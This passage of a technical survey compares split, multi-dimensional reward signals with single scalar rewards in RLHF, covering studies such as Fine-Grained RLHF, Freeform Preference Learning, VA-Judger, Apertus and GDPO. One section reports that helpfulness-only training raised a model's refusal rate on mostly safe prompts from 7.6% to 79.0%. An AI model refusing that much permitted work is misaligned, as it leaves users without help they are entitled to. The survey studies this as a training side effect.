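Fine-Grained RLHF also changes two things at once, because its rewards reflect both the type of error and its location. A second experiment isolates the effect of location. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using scores from an existing toxicity classifier as the only dimension. Before this training, the model's average toxicity score was 0.192. One reward at the end of each output lowered it to 0.130, while a reward after every sentence lowered it to 0.081. Some of the improvement in the question-answering experiment may therefore have come from locating the errors rather than separating them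 into categories.

### Letting annotators name the dimensions

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators write their own categories, whereas the researchers chose them in Fine-Grained RLHF. An annotator watches videos of two robots attempting the same task, names the ways they differ, and picks a winner for each. For example, one robot might move a piece of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, while the other uses a spatula but drops the toast. The annotator can record both facts without deciding which attempt was better overall.

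A single reward model learns from all these labels. It takes a video and the name of a dimension as input, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" as similar. For each label, it applies the Bradley–Terry model to the two attempts' scores on the named dimension.

Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) then trains a policy to imitate the recorded attempts, good and bad. Each attempt's scores form part of the policy's instructions and are not added together. An attempt at plating toast might have a speed score of 0.5 and a hygiene score of −2.1. After training, a user can request high scores on every dimension, or some other combination.

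The table compares success rates on four tasks with a real robot arm. The policy in the middle column learned from overall preferences but was otherwise trained in the same way. The last column shows a policy that imitated the original demonstrations and later successful attempts.

| Task | FPL | Overall preferences | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
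| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |

Torne and colleagues gave the overall-preference policy about as many labels as FPL got, except for folding shorts, where matching the number would have cost too much. They still spent more annotation time on that policy's labels than on FPL's.

The cube task favours FPL by design, because there are three bowls and a single quality score cannot specify which one the user wants. Without this task, FPL's average success rate is 73%, compared with 39% for overall preferences. The gap is still large, although each result comes from only 20 attempts.

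These results are better evidence for separate labels than for letting annotators choose the dimensions. In three of the four tasks, the researchers set the dimensions in advance. Annotators wrote their own only for the toast task. They used 41 different names across 295 pairs of videos, but the toast policy used five dimensions.

Torne and colleagues found that FPL's labels were about 1.85 times as fast to collect as overall preferences. Each label took less time because one viewing produced several. But at that rate, five labels for one pair would take about 2.7 times as long as a single overall label, so any saving depends on how useful the extra labels are.

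Two simulated tasks help to show when labelling each dimension is worthwhile. In an object-sorting task, FPL succeeded 84% of the time and a policy trained on overall preferences succeeded 79% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. In the other task, the demonstrations showed a robot putting a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. FPL learned to place it quickly on the right peg, taking about 35% less time than the policy trained on the same number of overall labels. Separate scores for speed and position let the robot combine fast placement with the right peg, a combination missing from its data.

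### Asking for a choice and the reasons

Annotators can also give an overall preference and name the dimensions behind it. In *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), people compared two generated videos with sound, chose the better one, and selected their reasons from a list: match to the prompt, agreement between sound and image, audio quality, video quality, and completeness. *VA-Judger* uses these choices instead of numerical ratings because different people use the same scale differently. The labels cover 9,146 difficult pairs of clips, with both clips in a pair made by the same model from the same prompt.

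VA-Judger is a judge model trained on these labels. It scores both clips from 1 to 10 on every dimension, explains the scores and chooses a winner. In the last stage of training, half of its reward depends on the choice and half on the reasons:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y^{*}] + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[s_{y^{*},d} > s_{\text{other},d}\big].$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the clip the person chose, $\hat{y}$ is the judge's choice, and $D$ is the set of dimensions the person named. Suppose someone chose a clip for its audio quality and its match to the prompt. If the judge picks the same clip but scores it higher only on audio, its reward is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

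This makes it harder for the judge to reach the right answer with invented reasons. However, the reward leaves out any dimension the person didn't name. People's accounts of their own reasons can also be unreliable, as the mixed effects of feedback in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments suggest.

On 1,150 new pairs, VA-Judger agreed with people 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the same model before training. For clips from video generators it hadn't seen in training, the figures were 63.4% and 55.0%. Huang, Tu and colleagues don't compare VA-Judger with a version rewarded only for the right choice, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the named reasons.

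They also used VA-Judger to train a video generator, LTX-2. Twenty people compared three versions of the generator on 200 prompts. They chose the one trained with VA-Judger 62.3% of the time, one trained on a set of automatic quality measures 27.6%, and the original 10.1%. The training kept VA-Judger's dimension scores partly separate. The audio score trained the part of the generator that produces sound, the video score trained the part that produces images, and the average of the other three trained both. But LTX-2 got worse on one quality that VA-Judger was supposed to judge. An automatic measure of how far sound and image drift apart rose from 0.43 to 0.59.

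### Why a weighted sum is still one score

The first argument for keeping one score is that a split reward that ends in a weighted sum is still a scalar reward, meaning a single number. In the A/B example, the accuracy-heavy weights turn Answer A's scores of 9, 4 and 3 into an overall reward of 6.8. GRPO calculates the advantage from that number alone, so a reward model that predicted 6.8 directly would produce the same update. Fine-Grained RLHF also produces a single number at each position in the text, because its formula adds up the weighted rewards there.

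The labels are also direct evidence about that number, because the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference in overall reward. With the accuracy-heavy weights, A's lead over B is 0.4. A label helps estimate that lead, but many other combinations of scores and weights would produce the same one. An ordinary reward model estimates the overall reward without choosing among them. If it is flexible enough, it can learn any weighted sum of the named dimensions, as well as qualities missing from the list and interactions between qualities. For example, it could learn that brevity is valuable only when the answer is correct, which a fixed weight for brevity can't express.

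A weighted sum of dimension scores therefore can't beat a single score by being more expressive. Any advantage must come from elsewhere, possibly from prior knowledge. A judge model's dimension scores draw on what it learned about clear writing before it was given any preference labels. Annotators who label each dimension also provide information that an overall label lacks. A fair test would therefore give the single-score model the same knowledge or the same annotation budget. Wu and colleagues roughly matched the cost per question, and Torne and colleagues matched the number of labels on most tasks.

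Another possible advantage is regularisation, or limiting a model so that it fits less of the noise in its training data. The Compositional Preference Models of Go and colleagues, for example, have only 14 weights to learn. But this advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows, and a single-score model trained on more data did slightly better than their best model.

The remaining possibility is a change to the optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into updates. Per-dimension normalisation is a small change of this kind. FPL makes a bigger one by giving the policy all the scores separately, and VA-Judger's scores train different parts of a video generator. The argument that a weighted sum is just one score doesn't apply to these methods, because they never reduce the dimensions to a single sum. For the same reason, their results are no evidence for splitting a reward and then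 adding the parts back together.

### The Apertus comparison

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, faced this choice while training Apertus, a family of open large language models led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. At one stage of training, a judge model scored answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The team averaged the four scores, then used DPO to train the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

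In a later stage, the policy wrote 8 or 12 new answers to every prompt, and the judge had to score them during training. To save time, the team wanted the judge to score only one of the four aspects. They tested this on 60,829 prompts with answers from a pool of 30 models. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, had already scored every answer on all four.

Simply correlating the scores would exaggerate how similar the aspects are. A hard prompt tends to lower all four scores, and a strong model tends to raise them. The team therefore adjusted every score $s$ on a given aspect:

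$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - P - M + T.$$

Here $P$ is the average score on that aspect for the same prompt, $M$ is the average for the same model, and $T$ is the average over all answers. The raw correlations ranged from 0.749 to 0.849. After the correction, they were still high:

| Pair of aspects | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness and instruction following | 0.748 |
| Truthfulness and honesty | 0.745 |
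| Helpfulness and honesty | 0.710 |
| Instruction following and honesty | 0.680 |
| Helpfulness and truthfulness | 0.644 |
| Instruction following and truthfulness | 0.641 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that scoring one aspect was a safe simplification. The table supports this more strongly than the individual correlations suggest, because the single aspect only has to replace the average of all four. If the four scores vary by similar amounts, the correlation between helpfulness and that average works out to about 0.88.

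To choose an aspect, they measured how often the judge gave the better answer a higher score on each aspect, using three benchmarks. The last row shows results for the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style.

| Benchmark | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 77.5% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
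| RM-Bench | 79.3% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| RM-Bench, hard subset | 67.9% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 80.4% |

Truthfulness had the highest average across the three benchmarks, only 0.2 points above helpfulness. The team still chose helpfulness because truthfulness correlated most weakly with the other aspects and so represented them less well.

The averages are similar, but some of the individual results differ widely. Truthfulness scored 12.5 points higher than helpfulness on the hard subset of RM-Bench and 11.3 points lower on the Focus subset of RewardBench 2. The judge was therefore measuring something different when it scored truthfulness than when it scored helpfulness, and a developer worried about attractive but false answers would have good reason to keep the truthfulness score.

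However, a better judge fixed the same weakness without the truthfulness dimension. Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer and much smaller than the Qwen3-235B it replaced, scored 80.9% on the hard subset using helpfulness alone, slightly better than the older judge had scored with truthfulness. This is probably the best evidence in the report for the one-score view.

The correlations are weaker evidence because all four scores came from the same judge model, and its overall assessment of an answer may have influenced each score (a halo effect). People might separate the aspects more clearly. The comparison also measured only how well each aspect's score identifies the better answer, not how training on that score affects a policy.

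### What one score leaves out

Supporters of separate dimensions have three main replies. The first is that no single score can represent preferences that form a cycle. This can happen even with one person. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second answer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A person who prefers whichever answer wins on more dimensions will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. A system that keeps the scores separate can follow the same rule. But most split rewards are combined in a weighted sum, which always puts the answers in a fixed order or ties them, so this reply counts against them too. Named dimensions also aren't necessary, because the General Preference Model can represent cycles without them.

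The second reply is that developers can't re-weight a single score for another user. If they know only that Answer A has a reward of 6.8 and Answer B 6.4, they can't tell that someone who weights the three dimensions equally would strongly prefer B. With the separate scores, they can work this out with simple arithmetic. Wu and colleagues changed the weight on relevance, kept the other two weights fixed, and showed that re-weighting can work in practice. The table gives the reward models' own measurements, and its relevance and accuracy columns show the share of text that the models classified as free of errors.

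| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Each version needed its own training run but no new labels. With FPL, a user can change the requested scores without even retraining the policy. Someone who prefers a single score could instead train a separate reward model for each user, but that would require enough labels from every user.

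The third reply is that a single score doesn't show what it rewards. For example, preference training for the smaller Apertus model used only the helpfulness score. During this training, the model's refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 79.0% on a set of prompts that look harmful but are mostly safe to answer. Some of those refusals were appropriate, but such a large increase suggests that the model became far too cautious. A helpfulness score doesn't reveal this problem, whereas a separate score for unnecessary refusals could. Developers can add a penalty to a single score, but only after they notice the problem.

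Splitting the reward helps only if the dimensions include the quality that goes wrong. The larger Apertus model also trained on the average of all four aspects, and its refusal rate still rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. When the right dimension is included, developers can test what each separate reward does. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer, as the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Even then, a dimension's name describes only what the developers meant to reward. The relevance model in that study agreed with annotators on just 69.6% of sentence parts, and most of its mistakes involved background information that was related to the question but didn't answer it.

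## Can overall labels identify separate dimensions?

A method that starts from overall labels has to infer the dimensions, the weights or both, and the labels may not contain enough information for this. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if an unlimited set of its choices would be enough to infer a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. The same test applies to dimensions. If two different decompositions would always produce the same labels, collecting more labels won't help determine which is right.

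### What one label shows

In the A/B example, Answer A leads by 4 points on accuracy and trails by 4 on clarity and 6 on brevity. If people chose without any randomness, a choice of A would mean that

$$4w_{\text{acc}} - 4w_{\text{clar}} - 6w_{\text{brev}} > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_{\text{acc}} > w_{\text{clar}} + 1.5\,w_{\text{brev}}.$$

The label restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat plane. If the weights are nonnegative and add up to one, a fifth of all possible weightings lie on A's side. Real choices are noisy, so a label only shifts the odds. The accuracy-heavy person chooses A with probability 0.60 and the equal-weights person with probability 0.12, so one choice of A multiplies the odds of accuracy-heavy weights over equal weights by five.

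All of this depends on knowing the scores. Without them, a choice of A shows only that A probably had the higher overall reward. A might have been better only on accuracy, only on clarity, or on every dimension.

A label carries at most one bit of information, and errors reduce that further. Suppose both answers were equally likely to have the higher reward, and the rater picks the one that does with probability $p$. The label then carries

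$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about the rewards. This is 0.19 bits if the rater follows the rewards 75% of the time, and 0.03 bits at 60%, the rate for the accuracy-heavy person on the A/B pair. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. If they shared the same rewards and made independent errors at a constant rate, each followed the rewards about 84% of the time, which gives 0.36 bits per label.

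By comparison, recording three scores from 1 to 10 for a single answer can take 10 bits. A method that turns one label into such scores must get nearly all of their content from the outputs, the judge model's prior knowledge, or the method's own assumptions. This isn't necessarily a problem, since a judge model can detect a factual mistake without a preference label, but the label can confirm very little of the judge's assessment. Labels are better suited to estimating weights, because the same weights apply to many pairs, while every new output has its own scores.

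### What ordinary training recovers

Many labels together can identify the overall reward. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study cases where the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong. They prove that ordinary training optimizes for the reward whose predicted preference probabilities (the chance that one output beats another for a given prompt) are closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

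If some reward fits the real preference probabilities exactly, training on enough data recovers those probabilities and the differences in reward. If no reward fits exactly, some error remains no matter how many labels there are. In a simulation with 131,072 labels, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and 6.6 points when it didn't. These results concern only the overall reward, not the dimensions behind it.

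### Why the axes are not unique

Suppose a decomposition has $K$ dimension scores $s$ and weights $w$. Take any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $M$, which is a way of mixing the scores that someone could undo. Define new scores $s' = Ms$ and new weights $w' = (M^{-1})^{\top}w$. Then

$$w'^{\top}s' = w^{\top}M^{-1}Ms = w^{\top}s.$$

Both sets of dimensions give every output the same overall reward, so they also give every label the same probability. Overall labels therefore cannot distinguish between the two sets, however many are collected.

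For example, accuracy and clarity can be replaced with their sum and their difference. The accuracy-heavy weights of 0.6 on accuracy, 0.2 on clarity and 0.2 on the third dimension then become 0.4 on the sum, 0.2 on the difference and 0.2 on the third dimension. Equal weights of one-third become one-third, zero and one-third.

| | Accuracy plus clarity | Accuracy minus clarity | Brevity | Overall, accuracy-heavy | Overall, equal weights |
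|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 13 | 5 | 3 | 6.8 | 5.33 |
| Answer B | 13 | −3 | 9 | 6.4 | 7.33 |

The overall rewards are the same as before, but a developer would interpret them differently. The two answers now tie on the first axis, and the person who had equal weights now seems to ignore the second. Requiring nonnegative weights doesn't rule out the new axes, because none of the weights on them are negative.

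The matrix has nine entries when there are three dimensions but only one when there is a single dimension, so the problem is minor in that case. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that labels from raters of differing reliability identify a single reward up to an added constant and a scale factor, which can be negative.

A method can still pick one set of axes by adding a rule. Decomposed Reward Models, for example, require the axes to be at right angles to each other. But such a rule doesn't make the axes reflect people's preferences.

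### Whether more raters or more answers help

Annotators who weight the dimensions differently provide more information. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns $K$ reward heads shared by all annotators and $K$ weights for each annotator. If at least $K$ annotators have weights that differ enough, their rewards determine the whole space of rewards that mixtures of the dimensions can produce.

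They still don't identify the axes, because transforming the shared scores by $M$ and every annotator's weights by its inverse leaves everyone's rewards unchanged, as the table above shows for two people. A developer can still find a new user's reward within the space from a few labels, but can't increase one head's weight on the assumption that it measures safety.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that each labeler's reward depends linearly on some of the hidden factors behind a text. In one example, the first labeler uses factors 1 to 4 and the second uses factors 3 to 5. They prove that, given enough variety among labelers, the factors all labelers share can be recovered, but only up to an invertible transformation. Factors 3 and 4 could therefore be recovered as mixtures of each other. The theorem also starts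 from noisy reward values for each labeler, which contain more information than choices between outputs.

Developers also need to know who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without this information, they can't tell from pooled labels which output has the higher average reward. Suppose three-quarters of users prefer A by 1 point and the rest prefer B by 4. B has the higher average reward, but by the Bradley–Terry formula about 55% of labels favour A. The share would be the same if all users preferred A by 0.21 points. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds a similar problem with models of how the values people place on different options vary together. Infinitely many such models give the same pairwise probabilities.

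Another approach lets raters report a conflict between dimensions. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. In their model, a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across dimensions, and the score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of those differences.

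This extra answer shows that the dimensions conflict, but not which ones. Suppose the three dimensions count equally and the A/B differences are +4, −4 and −6. Differences of −8, 0 and +2 have the same sum and the same spread, so each of the four answers would be as likely with either set. Yet with the second set, A loses on the first dimension and wins on the third, instead of the reverse. Drago and colleagues prove that with three or more dimensions, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the axes fit equally well. They also prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best fit.

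### When known scores are enough

Fixing the scores in advance removes the freedom to transform them, so the labels only have to determine the weights. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, estimate how many labels this takes. Their setting is multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants on several objectives from their behaviour or choices. They state that

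$$N = O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons are enough to estimate the weights on $d$ objectives with an error proportional to $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. They also give a lower bound of order $d/\epsilon^2$. Doubling the number of dimensions therefore roughly doubles the number of labels needed, and halving the error quadruples it.

The result assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the overall reward is a weighted sum of scores on each dimension, and that the score differences between options are bounded. These differences must also span all $d$ dimensions, meaning that no weighted combination of the scores is the same for both options in every pair. Cherukuri and Lala's proof treats the problem as logistic regression on the score differences, so it takes the scores as given and recovers only the weights, although they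 describe their goal as recovering a hidden reward with several parts.

The proof's steps give $\epsilon^4$ in the denominator, rather than the stated $\epsilon^2$. Standard results for logistic regression do give $\epsilon^2$, so the stated rate is probably right.

The spanning assumption matters in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that labels can identify the weights only along directions that affect reward differences. If one answer's lead in clarity always equalled its lead in brevity, labels could reveal the sum of the two weights but not each weight.

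Imperfect correlations between dimensions make their weights harder, but not impossible, to estimate. If the differences on two dimensions have a correlation of 0.75, an ordinary linear regression needs about 2.3 times as many examples to estimate each weight as precisely as it would if they were uncorrelated. The highest correlation in the Apertus comparison was about 0.75.

Pukdee and colleagues measure a similar property, which they call connectivity. With a linear reward, connectivity reflects how much the compared outputs differ along the direction in which they vary least. To see whether it matters on real data, they trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose pairs.

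| Training data | Average reward margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave better predictions than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the idea that varied comparisons help. UltraFeedback gave the best predictions, but the test pairs also came from it. With only four datasets that differ in many ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of connectivity.

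### Other ways to fix the axes

Sparsity, the assumption that each rater cares about only a few dimensions, can also favour one set of axes. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and another only about clarity. On the accuracy and clarity axes, each rater has a single nonzero weight. If the axes are instead the sum and difference of accuracy and clarity, the first rater has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the second has 0.5 and −0.5. A method that minimises the number of nonzero weights would therefore choose the accuracy and clarity axes.

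Assuming sparsity can also lead to the wrong axes. The person with equal weights has three nonzero weights on the original axes but only two after the transformation. If most raters resembled that person, the same method would combine accuracy and clarity into one dimension. Even when the method finds the right axes, it doesn't determine their order, sign or scale, and someone still has to work out what each one measures.

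A more direct solution is to tell raters which weights to use. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) specifies a list of weights for every comparison. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and everything else has 0, the label depends only on accuracy. Other comparisons use mixed weights. Because the weights are fixed in advance, they can't be changed to offset a different set of scores, so labels collected under enough different weight lists can identify the dimensions.

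Mu and colleagues assume that a teacher can compare any two behaviours under any weights and answer consistently. In their experiments, the teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards. On benchmark tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained directly on those rewards, and they did better on an energy-storage task and a highway-driving task. This shows that such labels can work, but the experiments didn't test whether people can provide them. A person can probably say which answer is more accurate, but may struggle to say which they would prefer if accuracy had a weight of exactly 0.6. If each comparison puts all the weight on one dimension, the method amounts to having people label each dimension.

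Extra labels on individual outputs can resolve other ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each output a reward with a mean and a standard deviation, so the model can represent disagreement. Comparisons alone can't identify both, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two anchor labels, which record whether an output's quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one.

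Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and an output exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time. Under a normal distribution, 4 is one standard deviation below the mean and 8 is one above it, so the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.

These labels identify the mean and spread of one overall reward, not separate quality dimensions. To anchor accuracy in the same way, someone would have to judge accuracy directly. In the experiments, the anchors came from other reward models or judge models rather than from people's choices.

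### Whether judges score dimensions separately

Scores from a judge model can fix the axes, but a halo effect may distort them.

Suppose a judge moves each score halfway towards the answer's average. Answer A's scores of 9, 4 and 3 become about 7.2, 4.7 and 4.2, and Answer B's scores of 5, 8 and 9 become about 6.2, 7.7 and 8.2. The differences (A minus B) shrink from +4, −4 and −6 to +1, −3 and −4. With the accuracy-heavy weights, B would now win by 0.8.

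Weights fitted to labels can compensate for this kind of halo. Weights of about 0.87, 0.07 and 0.07 restore A's lead of 0.4 and reproduce this person's preference on every other pair. The halo is therefore an invertible transformation that overall labels can't detect. A developer would conclude that the person hardly cares about clarity or brevity, although the true weight on each is 0.2.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for halo in a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, with 12 judge models and 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Good essays tend to do well on every dimension, so correlated scores alone aren't evidence of halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to account for essay quality, the difficulty of each dimension and the strictness of each judge, then measured how strongly what remained of each judge's scores was correlated across dimensions.

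The planned comparison suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained people, but the judges and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters:

| Essay set | Judges' halo, range | Judges' halo, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
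| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, partly because this check came after the first result was known. The measure is also unstable. The human raters' halo ranged from 0 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only them, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. At least on these essays, replacing a judge model with a person would not obviously reduce halo in the dimension scores.

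Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, use a different test of whether a judge can separate quality dimensions. For each dimension, they use human scores to divide texts into those whose score on that dimension is close to their other scores and those whose score is further away. They balance the two groups to have similar scores on the dimension being tested. A judge that can separate the dimensions should agree with people about equally well in both groups. CorrGap is the difference between the groups in the judge's correlation with human scores.

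As a check, they tested FactScore, which breaks a summary into small claims and compares each one with the source, so fluency and relevance should have little effect on its scores. Its CorrGap was at most 0.059 and not statistically significant, while ordinary judges using the same language models had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22 on the same dimension.

Li and Chaturvedi then tested ten language models on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of opinions. Every model had significant gaps on some dimensions, and larger models weren't reliably better. The table shows the average CorrGap for three models under different scoring methods.

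| Scoring method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dimension separately | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| Separately, with an instruction to ignore other dimensions | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| All dimensions together | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| DimCheck | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

DimCheck, the paper's own method, removes evidence about other dimensions from the judge's written reasoning and then asks for a new score. It reduced the gap by 10% to 15%, with little change in the judge's overall agreement with people. Simply telling the judge to ignore other dimensions had almost no effect.

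The two studies differ on whether separate scoring helps. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models, scoring each dimension in a separate request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. In Li and Chaturvedi's tests, separate scoring clearly reduced CorrGap only for Qwen3. The studies used different measures, so separate requests may make a judge's scores less alike without making them much more accurate.

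CorrGap is especially worrying for fitting weights. Judges tend to be less reliable on outputs like Answer A, which has high accuracy but low clarity and brevity, yet pairs containing such outputs best reveal how a person trades one dimension against another.

### Causal confusion

Even accurate scores can lead to the wrong explanation of a choice. Causal confusion occurs when a reward model rewards a feature that merely accompanied the real cause of the choice. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated the labels from a known reward, so they could check whether the learned reward was based on the right causes.

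They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

| Task | Test labels predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted new labels very well, but training on them produced much worse policies. The learned rewards also scored these policies higher than the successful ones, so the problem was in the rewards, not the policy training.

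In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in most of the training examples, so moving it closer to the mouth also moved it towards the back of the head. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the resulting policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even behind it.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, although it raised test accuracy only slightly. This supports naming a short list of relevant dimensions in advance. But if the list includes a dimension that people don't care about but that usually accompanies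 one they do, a model trained on the labels may still give it a large weight.

Using several raters helps only if they don't all choose for the same unwanted reason. Ng and colleagues point out that a misleading factor influencing every rater looks the same as a genuine preference. If every rater favours longer answers, length does affect their choices, but the labels can't show whether people would want it to.

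Ng and colleagues instead name the suspect feature, such as length, and keep only the hidden factors that are statistically independent of it. This could also discard useful qualities such as thoroughness, since thorough answers tend to be longer.

Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied comparisons and asking new questions as training reveals what the reward model has learned. For the feeding robot, this could mean comparing a spoon at the patient's mouth with one behind the patient's head.

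## Does splitting the label give a denser training signal?

A common argument for splitting a reward is that several rewards give the policy a denser training signal than one. "Denser" can mean three things. The signal could carry more information from each human label. It could give the outputs in a group more varied advantages, with fewer ties and fewer groups in which every advantage is zero. Or it could show which parts of an output earned the reward.

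Splitting a preference label by quality can't add information, because the label holds at most one bit however many scores a method derives from it. Splitting also doesn't show which parts of an answer deserve credit. For example, an accuracy score of 5 for Answer B shows that the answer contains mistakes, but not which sentences are wrong. Splitting can at most make the advantages more varied.

### Credit for parts of an output

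Placing credit within an output needs a separate method, and that method can work with a single overall reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model that gives a whole response one number, $R$. They divide this number in two steps:

1. They replace each sentence with alternative versions and measure how much the reward changes. From these changes, a bargaining rule from game theory computes a positive value $u_i$ for each sentence, which then receives the share $r_i = R\,u_i / \sum_j u_j$.
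2. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

If a method splits a response's reward of 6 into 3, 2 and 1 for its three sentences, the total is still 6. The split estimates how much each sentence contributed to the reward, but it adds no information about what people want.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a policy trained this way beat one trained with standard RLHF in 53% of comparisons and lost in 36.5%. But refining credit at the token level alone made early training less stable, especially with large update steps. Chen and colleagues argue that people judge whole responses, so very fine credit can amplify the reward model's errors.

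Fine-Grained RLHF had both separate qualities and located credit, but only because its annotators marked where each error occurred.

### Normalising each reward separately

Systems with several rewards usually add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, argue that this discards useful distinctions. Their method applies per-dimension normalisation:

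$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{s_{ik} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is the score of output $i$ on dimension $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension's scores within the group. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Suppose the policy writes two outputs for a prompt, and a program runs two checks on each, awarding 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one output passes neither check and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation (with the $G-1$ divisor) is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the better output passes both checks instead, the difference between the totals and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

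GDPO normalises each check first. When the second output passes both, it gets +0.707 from each check, or +1.414 altogether.

| Checks passed by the two outputs | Totals | Advantages, rewards added first | Advantages, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one | 0 and 1 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
| None, both | 0 and 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −1.414, +1.414 |
| One, both | 1 and 2 | −0.707, +0.707 | −0.707, +0.707 |
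| One each, but different checks | 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With only two outputs, GDPO changes how strongly a prompt affects the policy compared with other prompts. It doesn't change which output training favours.

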